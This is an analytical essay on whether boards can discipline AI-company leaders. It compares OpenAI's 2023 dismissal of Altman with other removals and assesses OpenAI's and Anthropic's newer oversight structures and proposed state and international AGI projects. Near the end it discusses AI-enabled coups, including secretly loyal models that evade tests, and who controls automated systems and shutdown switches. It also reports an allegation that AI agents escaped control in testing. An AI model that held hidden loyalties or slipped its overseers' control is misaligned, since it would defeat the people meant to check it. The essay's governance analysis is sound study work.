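| Who held the votes | The directors alone | Cousins, 50.5% | Sisters, about 61% | Five investors, about 40%; Kalanick's side also had a large block | Outside shareholders |
| What staff could take with them | Knowledge of how to build the models | Their labour and many customers' goodwill | The same, in theory | Little, as a group | Clients |
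| Ready employer | Microsoft | None | None | None for the whole group | The rival that the leavers founded |
| How fast work or revenue stopped | It did not, but staff threatened to leave at once | Within weeks | It did not | It did not | Clients left over months |
| Reasons given | No examples | Withholding information from the board | Yes, on the first day | Scandals already public | Results and spending, already public |
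| Did the removal hold? | No, five days | No, about two months | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a high price |

In both reversals, at OpenAI and at Market Basket in 2014, the leader's supporters could quickly make the company worth very little to whoever controlled it. Uber's staff did not try to do this, Saatchi's colleagues did it too slowly to save his job, and Demoulas's allies failed to do it a second time. Having another employer ready to hire the staff seems less closely tied to success than OpenAI's case alone would suggest. Market Basket's staff won in 2014 without one, and the Saatchi executives left for a firm they had created themselves.

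The reasons row is less clear-cut than it looks, because the 2014 board had a specific complaint, which Demoulas later admitted was fair, and still lost. Giving reasons may help a board keep doubtful employees at work, but it did not help the 2014 board once deliveries had stopped.

The row about votes matters more for OpenAI. In every removal that held, the board was backed by owners who wanted the leader gone and were prepared to accept the consequences. The sisters even replaced two directors who sided with their brother. Having owners' support does not guarantee that a removal will hold, since the cousins had a majority in 2014 and sold it. But OpenAI's directors had no owners behind them, and the investors with the most money at stake were working to bring Altman back. Denying investors a vote had also left the directors with no ally who had money when they needed one.

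### How often boards remove founders

Five dismissals at four companies cannot establish much, and the sample is unrepresentative. People remember Market Basket and OpenAI because the revolts were spectacular, and relying on such memorable cases makes boards look weaker than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that boards remove 1,000 leaders, staff revolt against ten of the removals, and five of the revolts succeed. Someone who collects cases from newspaper stories about revolts will find that half of the removals failed, when the true figure is one in 200.

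Research on start-ups gives a better idea of ordinary leadership changes. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), the business scholar Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Four in five founders were forced to give up the post, and few of these changes made the news.

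Companies whose staff resist a leader's removal don't usually collapse afterwards. Start-ups that replace a founder do tend to perform worse, but boards are more likely to replace founders when a company is already in trouble. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), accounted for this by using changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which make it easier or harder to hire an executive from outside. These changes affect whether a founder is replaced but don't depend on how well the start-up is doing. They found that replacing the founder improved performance.

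A board that removes a founder normally succeeds, and on this evidence it is often right to do so. It is doubtful how far this applies to OpenAI, because venture investors sat on the boards of many of these start-ups and usually supported the change or had asked for it. Most of the companies were also small, and few of the founders could have taken nearly the whole staff to one of the richest companies in the world. A fairer comparison would be with removals that the main investors opposed, at companies whose staff could easily find work elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted those, and there may be too few for a count to be useful.

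## Oversight rules adopted since 2023 and whether they would hold

OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed in November 2023 but still could not keep Altman out. Since then, OpenAI has agreed new rules with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and Anthropic has set out a quite different design in the prospectus for its share listing. Both can be tested against a case in which the overseers dismiss the chief executive, most of the staff object, and the main investors side with the staff.

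### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh both a stated public purpose and shareholders' interests. The nonprofit above it became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

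According to OpenAI, the Foundation started with about 26% of the new company, and employees and investors other than Microsoft started with about 47%. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27%. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, so its control does not depend on its percentage. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that only the Foundation's board could appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation kept those shares. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole", so other shareholders might have it too.

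The company's board now ordinarily decides whether to dismiss Altman. If it refused to dismiss him, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people who would. However, the two boards have mostly the same members. At the restructuring, the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. OpenAI promised that within a year, by late October 2026, at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

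The Foundation had eight directors in May 2026, and the two who did not also sit on the company's board would have needed at least three of the others to reach a majority of five. Schizer concluded that a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive, but that conclusion applied only until October 2025, and a majority may no longer be enough. If, hypothetically, the threshold were now two-thirds, a dismissal would need six votes, and Altman and two allies could block it.

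Directors who sit on both boards know the business and are unlikely to set one board against the other. But a Foundation director who has spent the year approving the company's budget and fundraising would find it hard to decide that the same company needs a new leader. OpenAI agreed to train such directors every year on their separate duties, using the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

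Another commitment requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. The commitment might not cover a dismissal like Altman's. The 2023 directors complained mainly about his honesty, and a court might treat a chief executive's dishonesty as an ordinary management problem rather than a safety issue. If it did, the company's directors would have to weigh shareholders' interests too.

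The directors in 2023 owed investors nothing, but they lost because staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. The restructuring changed much less about that leverage. It removed the limits on what employees could earn from their equity, so they have more to lose if a dismissal frightens investors. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, so OpenAI could look elsewhere if the two fell out. But OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever came first. If Microsoft hired OpenAI's researchers under those terms, it could still use much of what they know.

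Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was at least an attempt to do so. Its failure is better evidence for Weissman's conclusion than the lack of other attempts, because a board that executives obey may rarely need to use its powers.

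OpenAI's new rules would probably not have changed the outcome in 2023, because they protect the Foundation's legal rights from investors, who never took those rights away. A new dismissal might still hold, but for reasons other than the restructuring: OpenAI has more staff, fewer of them know Altman personally, and today's directors have better relations with investors.

### The power to stop a release

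The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power may be easier to use than dismissal. OpenAI promised California a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors.

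Staff would have to accept much less if the committee halted a release than if the board replaced the chief executive. Everyone would keep their job, nobody would have to work under an unfamiliar leader, and the committee could lift the halt when the company fixed the problem. Employees might complain about a late product, but it is hard to imagine 97% of them threatening to leave over one. Investors would mind more if a competitor released first.

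The committee still depends on the executives to describe the risks accurately. If Altman misled it about a review, as Murati testified he had misled her, its power to stop releases would be of little use until somebody found out. If executives repeatedly evaded the committee, its members would have to ask the full board to dismiss those executives, which would raise the same problem as in 2023. Only the chair has to stay off the company's board, so the other members could have approved the budget of a product they review.

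Few other developers give directors even this much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR updated in December 2025, compares 12 developers' policies. Microsoft's policy left the final decision on deploying a risky model to executive officers or their delegates. Google DeepMind sent its plans to internal councils. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided, then informed the board and the trust described below. A board can overrule executives without a written policy because they answer to it, but without such a policy, the board may not hear about a decision until after the release.

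### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. She could ask a court to act if the Foundation's directors breached their duties to the mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. He can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent.

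OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, or a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's special shares. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice. He can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, and three weeks is long enough to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

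The 2023 settlement would probably have required no notice to California, because it left the company's ownership, mission and charter unchanged. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That phrase might cover such a settlement, but a legal dispute over it could last longer than the crisis did, which was five days. Even with notice, neither state's attorney general can order researchers to stay.

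The oversight rules adopted since 2023 could still help a board under pressure. A director facing demands to resign could reply that the state was watching and that any settlement had to serve the mission. In 2023, Altman's allies could telephone the directors all weekend, but nobody called on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Critics want California to use its existing powers more. A coalition letter published by the Economic Security Project asks Attorney General Bonta to examine whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments and whether its governance is independent enough.

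Bonta, the California Attorney General, has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses the Foundation and the company of misleading the public about their safeguards and of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

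He brought the claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally, rather than for breach of the 2025 memorandum. If he wins, a judge could impose penalties and order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The order would bind the company whoever ran it, and neither a letter from employees nor an investor's conditions for the next funding round could reverse it.

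The lawsuit may give the Foundation's directors a stronger reason to supervise the company, since the Foundation is also a defendant, but it does not help the Foundation dismiss anyone. Defendants in the same case also have reasons to stand together. Bonta's complaint about information is more worrying for the 2025 agreement. OpenAI promised him regular meetings and timely information about its operations, yet he alleges that it answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a state with subpoena powers has had trouble learning what happened inside OpenAI, and the part-time directors of a charity could have even more trouble.

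### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

OpenAI plans to list its shares on a stock exchange, which would not by itself give investors control of the board. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, with exceptions for one existing class, and it could sell the public shares that carry no such vote.

If OpenAI's shares were publicly traded, employees could eventually sell on any trading day, so one investor could no longer hold up their sale as Thrive did. But they would also see the value of their holdings fall within minutes of an announcement. In 2023 they could only guess how Altman's dismissal had affected the value of their units.

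After a listing, directors would also have to be more careful about what they told people. US-listed companies must report a chief executive's departure within four business days. They need not explain it, but investors can sue if the explanation they give is misleading. Delaware law also makes it easier for shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation to sue directors for failing to balance the required interests. Shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue before a listing, which is $10 billion worth at a $500 billion company, but only $2 million worth afterwards.

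OpenAI might also try to renegotiate the agreement. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI would go back to the attorneys general to ask for changes if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. They could refuse, but the pressure for changes would come when employees, investors and the Foundation itself all stood to gain from a higher price.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

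Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave people with no financial stake in it the power to choose most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who choose their own successors. The trust owns a special share that lets it elect directors but carries no right to profits. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and later three.

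By October 2026, Anthropic's trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that one of the four was vacant. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held two of the other three. They would be hard to call inexperienced in board matters, as Sutskever called his fellow directors at OpenAI.

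The vacancy mattered because the chief executive broke tied board votes under the rules in force before the listing. If the trust's three directors had voted to dismiss Dario Amodei and the other three had voted to keep him, he could apparently have broken the tie himself. Anthropic was expected to change its charter again before the listing and may have dropped this rule. Control of OpenAI's board shifted in 2023 partly because three directors left and nobody replaced them, so the trustees have good reason to fill their seats promptly.

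Anthropic designed another special share for its planned November 2026 listing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, a firm owned by the seven co-founders will hold the share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that firm for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also carried no vote in 2023.

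According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no say over daily management or strategy. It would have to act through its four directors, who could dismiss Amodei as chief executive if they agreed to. If they refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. But Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, could stay on as directors because the founders' share elects them. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, began by removing Altman and Brockman from the board.

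Shareholders' power over the trust is less clear. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in Anthropic's charter, which required the trust's consent before anyone could convert the trust's special share. loops inferred that the power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The prospectus adds a class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz (2026) read the full prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

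If that reading is correct, Anthropic's rules give its staff a formal way to do what OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. OpenAI employees who wanted their chief executive back had to threaten to destroy the company, whereas Anthropic's could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust. A vote would be much less dangerous, and a secret ballot would spare doubters the fear of being missing from a public list. The founders would need employees' votes, so employees who thought the trust was right could support it. But the trust would be weakest against a popular leader with a loyal staff, which is when an independent overseer is most likely to be the only check left.

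The trust should do better against investors. Public shareholders cannot elect a majority of directors however many shares they buy, and the trustees own no shares whose value might sway them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, who argues that public benefit status is meant to help directors turn down a rich buyer they distrust. That status would help less if Amazon or Google offered jobs to researchers who wanted to follow a dismissed founder, because the researchers could resign without the directors' permission.

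Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests asking whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That is a fair test, but pausing a release is a smaller decision than dismissing a chief executive. Anthropic's overseers seem better placed than OpenAI's to make the larger decision, though no better placed to keep the staff afterwards. Outsiders cannot be confident of either point while the trust agreement remains unpublished.

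### Helping a board judge better

OpenAI's directors acted on a file that came mostly from one executive, and they had few other ways to learn about the company. A board could have a standing right to question any employee and a small staff of its own to conduct the interviews. Routine interviews would also make secrecy easier, because talking to the general counsel in October would not alert anyone to a dismissal in November. OpenAI partly adopted this approach in the California memorandum, which promised the Foundation reasonable access to the company's personnel and resources and let the Foundation's board decide any dispute about what the Foundation needs.

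The objection to letting directors question staff is that executives cannot run a company if every unhappy subordinate can complain to the board. Directors would hear grudges as well as warnings and might not be able to tell them apart. Staff might also say little, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 in a dispute over contacts with outsiders. If directors can question staff, the company needs to promise that nobody will suffer for answering.

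Aghion and Tirole identify a subtler drawback, which is that a subordinate who expects the principal to investigate and overrule her has less reason to investigate for herself. Suppose the principal's chance of being informed rises from 20% to 60%, but the subordinate's falls from 90% to 50% as a result. The chance that at least one of them knows enough to decide drops from 92% to 80%. That might be a bad trade for product decisions, but it is a good one for judging whether the chief executive is honest, since nobody should rely on the chief executive for that information.

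Directors can also prepare their reasons in advance, as Market Basket's second board did with its written list of requests. OpenAI's directors might have asked Altman in writing to tell them about major releases beforehand and to disclose his financial interests. This would have warned him that they were losing patience and given him a chance to improve, which is fairer and might have made the dismissal unnecessary.

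A written record can be misused. Directors who have already made up their minds can set demands they expect the chief executive to fail, and lawyers can present any busy executive's missed emails as a pattern. Specific public accusations also risk a defamation suit and might expose whoever supplied the evidence. Even a dismissal made for good reasons can fail, as it did for Market Basket's first board in 2014.

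Suspending a chief executive before dismissing him gives a board time to find out whether dismissal is justified. The directors could have put Altman on paid leave for a month, named an outside investigator and told the staff that they had not yet decided. Employees can more easily wait for a report than accept a final decision from people they hardly know. Altman and his supporters would have had to oppose an inquiry, which is harder than opposing an unexplained dismissal.

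But suspension also gives the chief executive time to organise. The process at Market Basket took 104 days, and suspending several of an AI developer's leaders for that long would do serious harm. Competitors would start trying to recruit its researchers on the first day. Altman would have had as many allies and as good an offer from Microsoft if the board had suspended him instead of dismissing him. Suspension probably works only if it is short and someone the staff trust is in charge meanwhile.

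### Keeping the company together

Every board needs to know who would take over if the chief executive fell ill, so it can choose a successor without revealing any plan to dismiss anyone. As part of the same planning, it should ask the successor whether they would serve after a dismissal and what they would need to know before defending one. OpenAI's directors would have learned from Murati's answer that she was not ready to defend a dismissal.

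A successor chosen in advance benefits if the chief executive is removed, which makes her a less reliable witness against him. He may also see her as a rival and keep her away from the investors and staff whose confidence she would need. She may also promise to take over when the company is calm, then back out in a crisis like the one in November 2023. A board could reduce these risks by preparing two people, though they might then compete with each other.

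Microsoft's job offer would have been weaker if its contract had limited hiring from OpenAI, for example to 20 employees in the six months after a change of chief executive. Such clauses are hard to defend in California, where the law voids most restraints on taking another job. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and other companies over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. A narrow clause in a genuine partnership is more likely to survive in court than those agreements were, but employees who had not consented to it would still lose some of their freedom to leave a board they thought incompetent.

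A ban on Microsoft hiring OpenAI's staff would also leave every other employer free to hire them. A better version would let Microsoft hire anyone, but it would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and methods if it took on more than a set number of staff after a dismissal. Researchers could still leave, though they would have to start again without the models they had built. Microsoft would presumably have demanded a lower price for its investment in return, and OpenAI needed the money.

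Equity terms could also give employees less reason to fear a change of leader. In the earlier example, the engineer with $2 million in units had a 30% chance of selling them without Altman and a 90% chance if he returned. If the buyers had put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the sale closes, and had no right to withdraw over a change of chief executive, her chance without him might have been 80%. His return would then have been worth $200,000 to her instead of $1.2 million.

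Investors would offer a lower price if they had to give up that right, because they were paying partly for Altman's ability to raise money and keep researchers, and the company might be worth less if he left. Employees would therefore receive less for their shares in exchange for a protection that most of them might never need. The escrow would cover only the shares in that sale. No contract can guarantee the value of employees' other shares, but a board can promise on the first day that it will not cancel anyone's vested equity.

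### When the board is wrong

All these measures would also strengthen a board that was making a mistake. The directors who dismissed Altman had checked their evidence poorly, and within two days some of them were willing to consider a merger with Anthropic. Someone who thinks they were about to wreck OpenAI will see the staff letter as the check that worked. The Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees both choose their own successors, so outsiders have few ways to replace them if they govern badly.

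Reforms that make justified dismissals more likely to hold could do the same for mistaken ones. As a rough illustration, suppose boards attempt ten dismissals, seven justified and three mistaken. If only 20% of each kind hold, an average of 1.4 justified and 0.6 mistaken dismissals last. If reforms raise that share to 80%, the averages rise to 5.6 and 2.4, so 4.2 more justified dismissals last, along with 1.8 more mistaken ones. The reforms are harmful overall if a mistaken dismissal does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a justified one does good, which is quite possible at a company that depends heavily on one leader.

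Better information affects both whether a board's decision to dismiss someone is sound and whether the dismissal holds. This is the best argument for giving directors access to staff, written records and time for an inquiry before they try to make dismissals harder to reverse. Restrictions on hiring are the most worrying of the proposals because they would help a foolish board as much as a wise one and take away a remedy that employees can use without anyone's permission.

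An outside review could limit the damage from a mistaken dismissal. A rule could let the board suspend a chief executive on its own but require it to publish an investigator's findings, perhaps within 30 days, before making the dismissal final. WilmerHale's review of the 2023 dismissal could not serve this purpose because it came after Altman had returned and produced no public report. This would work only if neither the directors nor the chief executive chose the reviewer during the dispute, so OpenAI could name one now, before another dispute begins.

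## Whether the lesson applies to other AI developers

The OpenAI case suggests that people with legal power over an AI developer cannot discipline its leaders when the staff and investors side with those leaders, but that is a lot to conclude from one dismissal. Several features of November 2023 helped Altman, and other developers lack some of them. Imagining the crisis without each feature is a rough way to find out how much the claim depends on it.

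### What the claim depends on

- Skilled staff were scarce. Few people could train the largest models, and OpenAI could not have replaced them in time. If it could have, a walkout would have meant some late products, and the directors could have sat it out. But staff need not be rare if they can stop the business fast enough. Market Basket's drivers nearly ruined their employer in 2014.
- Microsoft had computing power, a licence to OpenAI's models and jobs for the staff. Without such a partner, the researchers would have scattered among several employers and started again without the models. Fewer would have gone, and letting OpenAI fail would have stopped some of the work for a while. The claim is much weaker in this case.
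- Employees owned equity that a crisis could make worthless. Take this away and the claim loses little, because people who cared only about the work also wanted the company to survive.
- Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the board's decision within days. A judge or regulator with that power could have kept the directors in their seats and perhaps restrained Microsoft, but could not have made researchers come to work.
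- The directors withheld their reasons. Had they explained themselves on Friday, some employees would probably have waited, so the claim would be a little weaker.

The lesson seems to apply to any developer where the leader's supporters can quickly remove or stop most of what makes the developer valuable, and the overseers are unwilling to accept that loss. If either condition is missing, a repeat of 2023 is unlikely.

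### A listed company

If every share carries one vote, investors who side with a dismissed chief executive can elect new directors to reappoint that person, without having to threaten anybody. The claim therefore holds almost by law. But directors backed by most shareholders have an ally with money at stake who wants the leader gone, which OpenAI's directors lacked.

Directors could still lose because a shareholder vote would come too late. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, and a contested vote usually takes much longer, while OpenAI's crisis lasted five days. Directors would have to guess from phone calls and the share price whether shareholders supported them, while employees were already signing letters.

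Shareholders with many holdings might tolerate a walkout better than OpenAI's investors did. If a developer's researchers moved to Microsoft, a pension fund that owned shares in both companies would lose money on the developer but might gain some on Microsoft.

Many technology companies don't give every share an equal vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so directors who dismissed him could expect him to replace them, whatever the staff thought. Wider ownership does not solve this by itself. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes developing AGI inside companies with shareholders around the world. One commenter on the paper thought this could work only if existing holdings were diluted or redistributed, so that a few early investors did not keep the votes.

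Google DeepMind differs because it belongs to a listed company, Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive can dismiss the chief executive of DeepMind, and Alphabet owns the computers and the models. It pays employees in shares whose price depends on much more than DeepMind. A popular head of DeepMind could still take researchers to a competitor, but not to a partner that already had a licence to everything they had built. The lesson therefore applies only weakly to DeepMind's leadership. It matters more for Alphabet's, because the company's two founders together hold a majority of the votes.

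### A laboratory run by a state

A government has powers over its own laboratory that no company board has. It can criminalise taking secrets to another employer, own the computers, and post guards at the door. It also pays for everything, so investors can't delay a funding round to save a chief executive they support.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how secrecy can limit dissent. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled resigning in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its own bomb. He was free to go but agreed not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but President Truman probably never saw it. Secrecy kept both the resignation and the petition from spreading as the OpenAI letter did.

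Those scientists were objecting to a policy rather than defending a boss. The nearest American example of a government disciplining a popular scientific leader was in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. Many scientists protested, and the weapons programme continued. But Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos nine years earlier and was only a consultant, so the commission faced a much easier test than OpenAI's directors did.

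Secrecy law can stop a researcher from working for a competitor, but she can still retire, or stay and do very little. A government with no independent courts could punish her for either. The US government would find that much harder, and would have to rely on pay, patriotism and the lack of better places to work.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is a detailed plan for a US government project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could allow or forbid large training runs and certain uses of a trained model. The plan does not list choosing or dismissing the project's head among the board's main powers. The President could order an immediate halt to training.

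Under the board's voting rule, a supermajority would have to approve each major step, such as starting a training run or using a new model internally. If the board had five members and needed four votes to approve, any two could stop the project by voting no. At OpenAI, by contrast, four of six directors had to act together to remove Altman, and he stayed in charge if they did nothing. Withholding permission is easier than removing someone, and it would not require the board to have a successor ready.

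Any staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent danger would also have the formal power to halt a training run at once. Employees loyal to a dismissed leader could abuse this power to go on strike. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledges the risk of sabotage and suggests requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour. It also recommends a dissent procedure, something OpenAI's doubters lacked in 2023. A three-person panel would hear a complaint, and a surrogate could speak for an employee who wanted to remain anonymous.

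The board would be weakest against a laboratory head whom the President supported. One of the plan's models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. If a President can dismiss members of a board overseeing an AI project in the same way, they could lose their posts faster than Toner and McCauley did, even if no employees signed a letter against them. In a state laboratory, then, the staff matter less, and the head of government has the role that investors had at OpenAI.

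### A laboratory owned by several governments

Proposals for an international AI project are usually much clearer about what the laboratory would build than about who could dismiss its leaders. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. A dismissed leader could not take them to a company like Microsoft, because no other institution could lawfully do the work. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who could dismiss the leader. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of AI development.

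Oddly, the plan removes the staff's main means of resisting a bad decision, whether by the overseers or the laboratory's own leaders, before settling who the overseers are.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding countries would hold 15% between them. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would normally have by itself. A listed set of major decisions would need two-thirds.

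The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. As a customer, it could not dismiss a supplier's chief executive. Its closest equivalent power under the treaty is choosing which laboratory to hire, which is on the list of major decisions. Ending a contract is not on the list. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could end the contract on its own but would need more votes to hire another company. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem, because they could remove Altman but could not find a successor the staff would follow.

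The contractor's employees would also keep their bosses, their equity and most of their bargaining power. So would employees of private developers if the "Frontier AI Collaborative" discussed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) bought access to their models. However, Forethought's plan would weaken employees' threat to leave, because member countries would agree to stop frontier training outside the project.

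*Building CERN for AI* (2025), a blueprint by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the clearest answer on dismissal. A board of political representatives from member countries would appoint the executive director and replace them "if necessary". Votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. At CERN, the European physics laboratory the proposal is named after, each member state has one vote on the council that appoints the director-general, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

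That board would receive quarterly reports and have no role in daily operations, so it would know little about the laboratory from day to day. A separate board would carry out internal audits protected from management's influence. Such audits might have helped OpenAI's directors a good deal. But CFG also wants internationally recognised founders with the stature to attract the best researchers. Staff loyalty would make such founders harder to dismiss, as it did with Altman.

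Whether divided owners are weaker than a single board depends more on their voting rule than on how many there are. Suppose each of nine governments independently has a 70% chance of supporting a justified dismissal.

| Who must agree | Chance that the dismissal passes |
|---|---|
| One government acting alone | 70% |
| Any five of the nine | 90% |
| Any six of the nine | 73% |
| One particular government and any five others | 56% |

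Nine owners are more likely to act than one under a simple majority, but less likely to if one of them has a veto. Forethought's rule for major decisions resembles the last row, since according to its summary two-thirds of the nine founding members must also agree and the United States has enough votes to block. Real governments would not decide independently, because a leader threatened with dismissal could offer one of them a data centre or warn another that the successor would favour a rival.

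Joint owners may also keep important assets under their own control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes plans in the 1940s for an international air force. The founders of the United Nations settled for a promise that countries would make their own forces available under special agreements, but countries have not concluded any such agreement in eight decades. Forethought's proposal is meant to prevent something similar. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The proposal would also split the encrypted models among the founding members, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use the models.

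If the whole staff objected, these arrangements would still let the owners stop the laboratory, but not run it. A government that switched off the computers to enforce a dismissal would be making much the same threat as OpenAI's directors made by holding out. The laboratory's leader might reasonably doubt that the government would carry out the threat.

### When AI does the work

All of these settings still depend on people who can refuse to work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this check on leaders who want to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders, leak plans or leave. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, a leader needs only the systems to obey. Heads of AI companies or governments might make the systems openly loyal to themselves, build in a secret loyalty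 that tests do not detect, or keep the most capable systems for a small group.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its AI model Claude should behave, includes a version of this argument. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and that Claude should think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

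At OpenAI, however, the staff forced the board to reverse a decision it had a legal right to make. Automation would have weakened the staff's leverage there too. In the earlier example, a director valued OpenAI without Altman at 100, his return at 40 and the company's collapse at 0. If she thought a mass resignation 80% likely, holding out was worth only 20, so she should have taken him back. Now suppose AI systems could keep the company running well enough that she would still value it at 50 after everybody left. Holding out would then be worth 20 plus 80% of 50, or 60. That is more than the 40 she assigned to his return, so she should refuse to take him back.

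Automation would also make losing the staff less damaging to a chief executive who defied the board. He would probably benefit before the board did, because executives direct the automated systems every day, while outside directors may not have a login. Automation removes the employees' influence on a dispute between a board and its chief executive, but either side could still win.

Automation may also increase the staff's power before reducing it. If AI does 95% of the work and 30 people do the rest, those 30 may be harder to replace than OpenAI's 770 employees were, and a group that small can agree on a plan more easily. They might also be unusually close to the chief executive, who would have chosen them. A partly automated developer could therefore be harder to oversee than OpenAI was in 2023.

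Once almost all the work is automated, effective control belongs to whoever can direct the systems and the computers. If a board dismisses its chief executive, it immediately matters whose passwords still work, who can change the models' instructions, and whose orders the data centre's operator accepts. If the computers belong to a partner, as OpenAI's did, the partner may have to choose between two people who both claim to be in charge. Unless the directors have settled these matters in the partner's contract and tested the arrangements beforehand, a few loyal administrators could return a dismissed leader to power, as 747 employees' signatures helped to do for Altman.

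Even in a state project, carrying out a shutdown order may depend on one person. Under the US plan, the data centres would have no outside connection, so the President could not shut them down remotely and would have to send the order to a designated member of staff.

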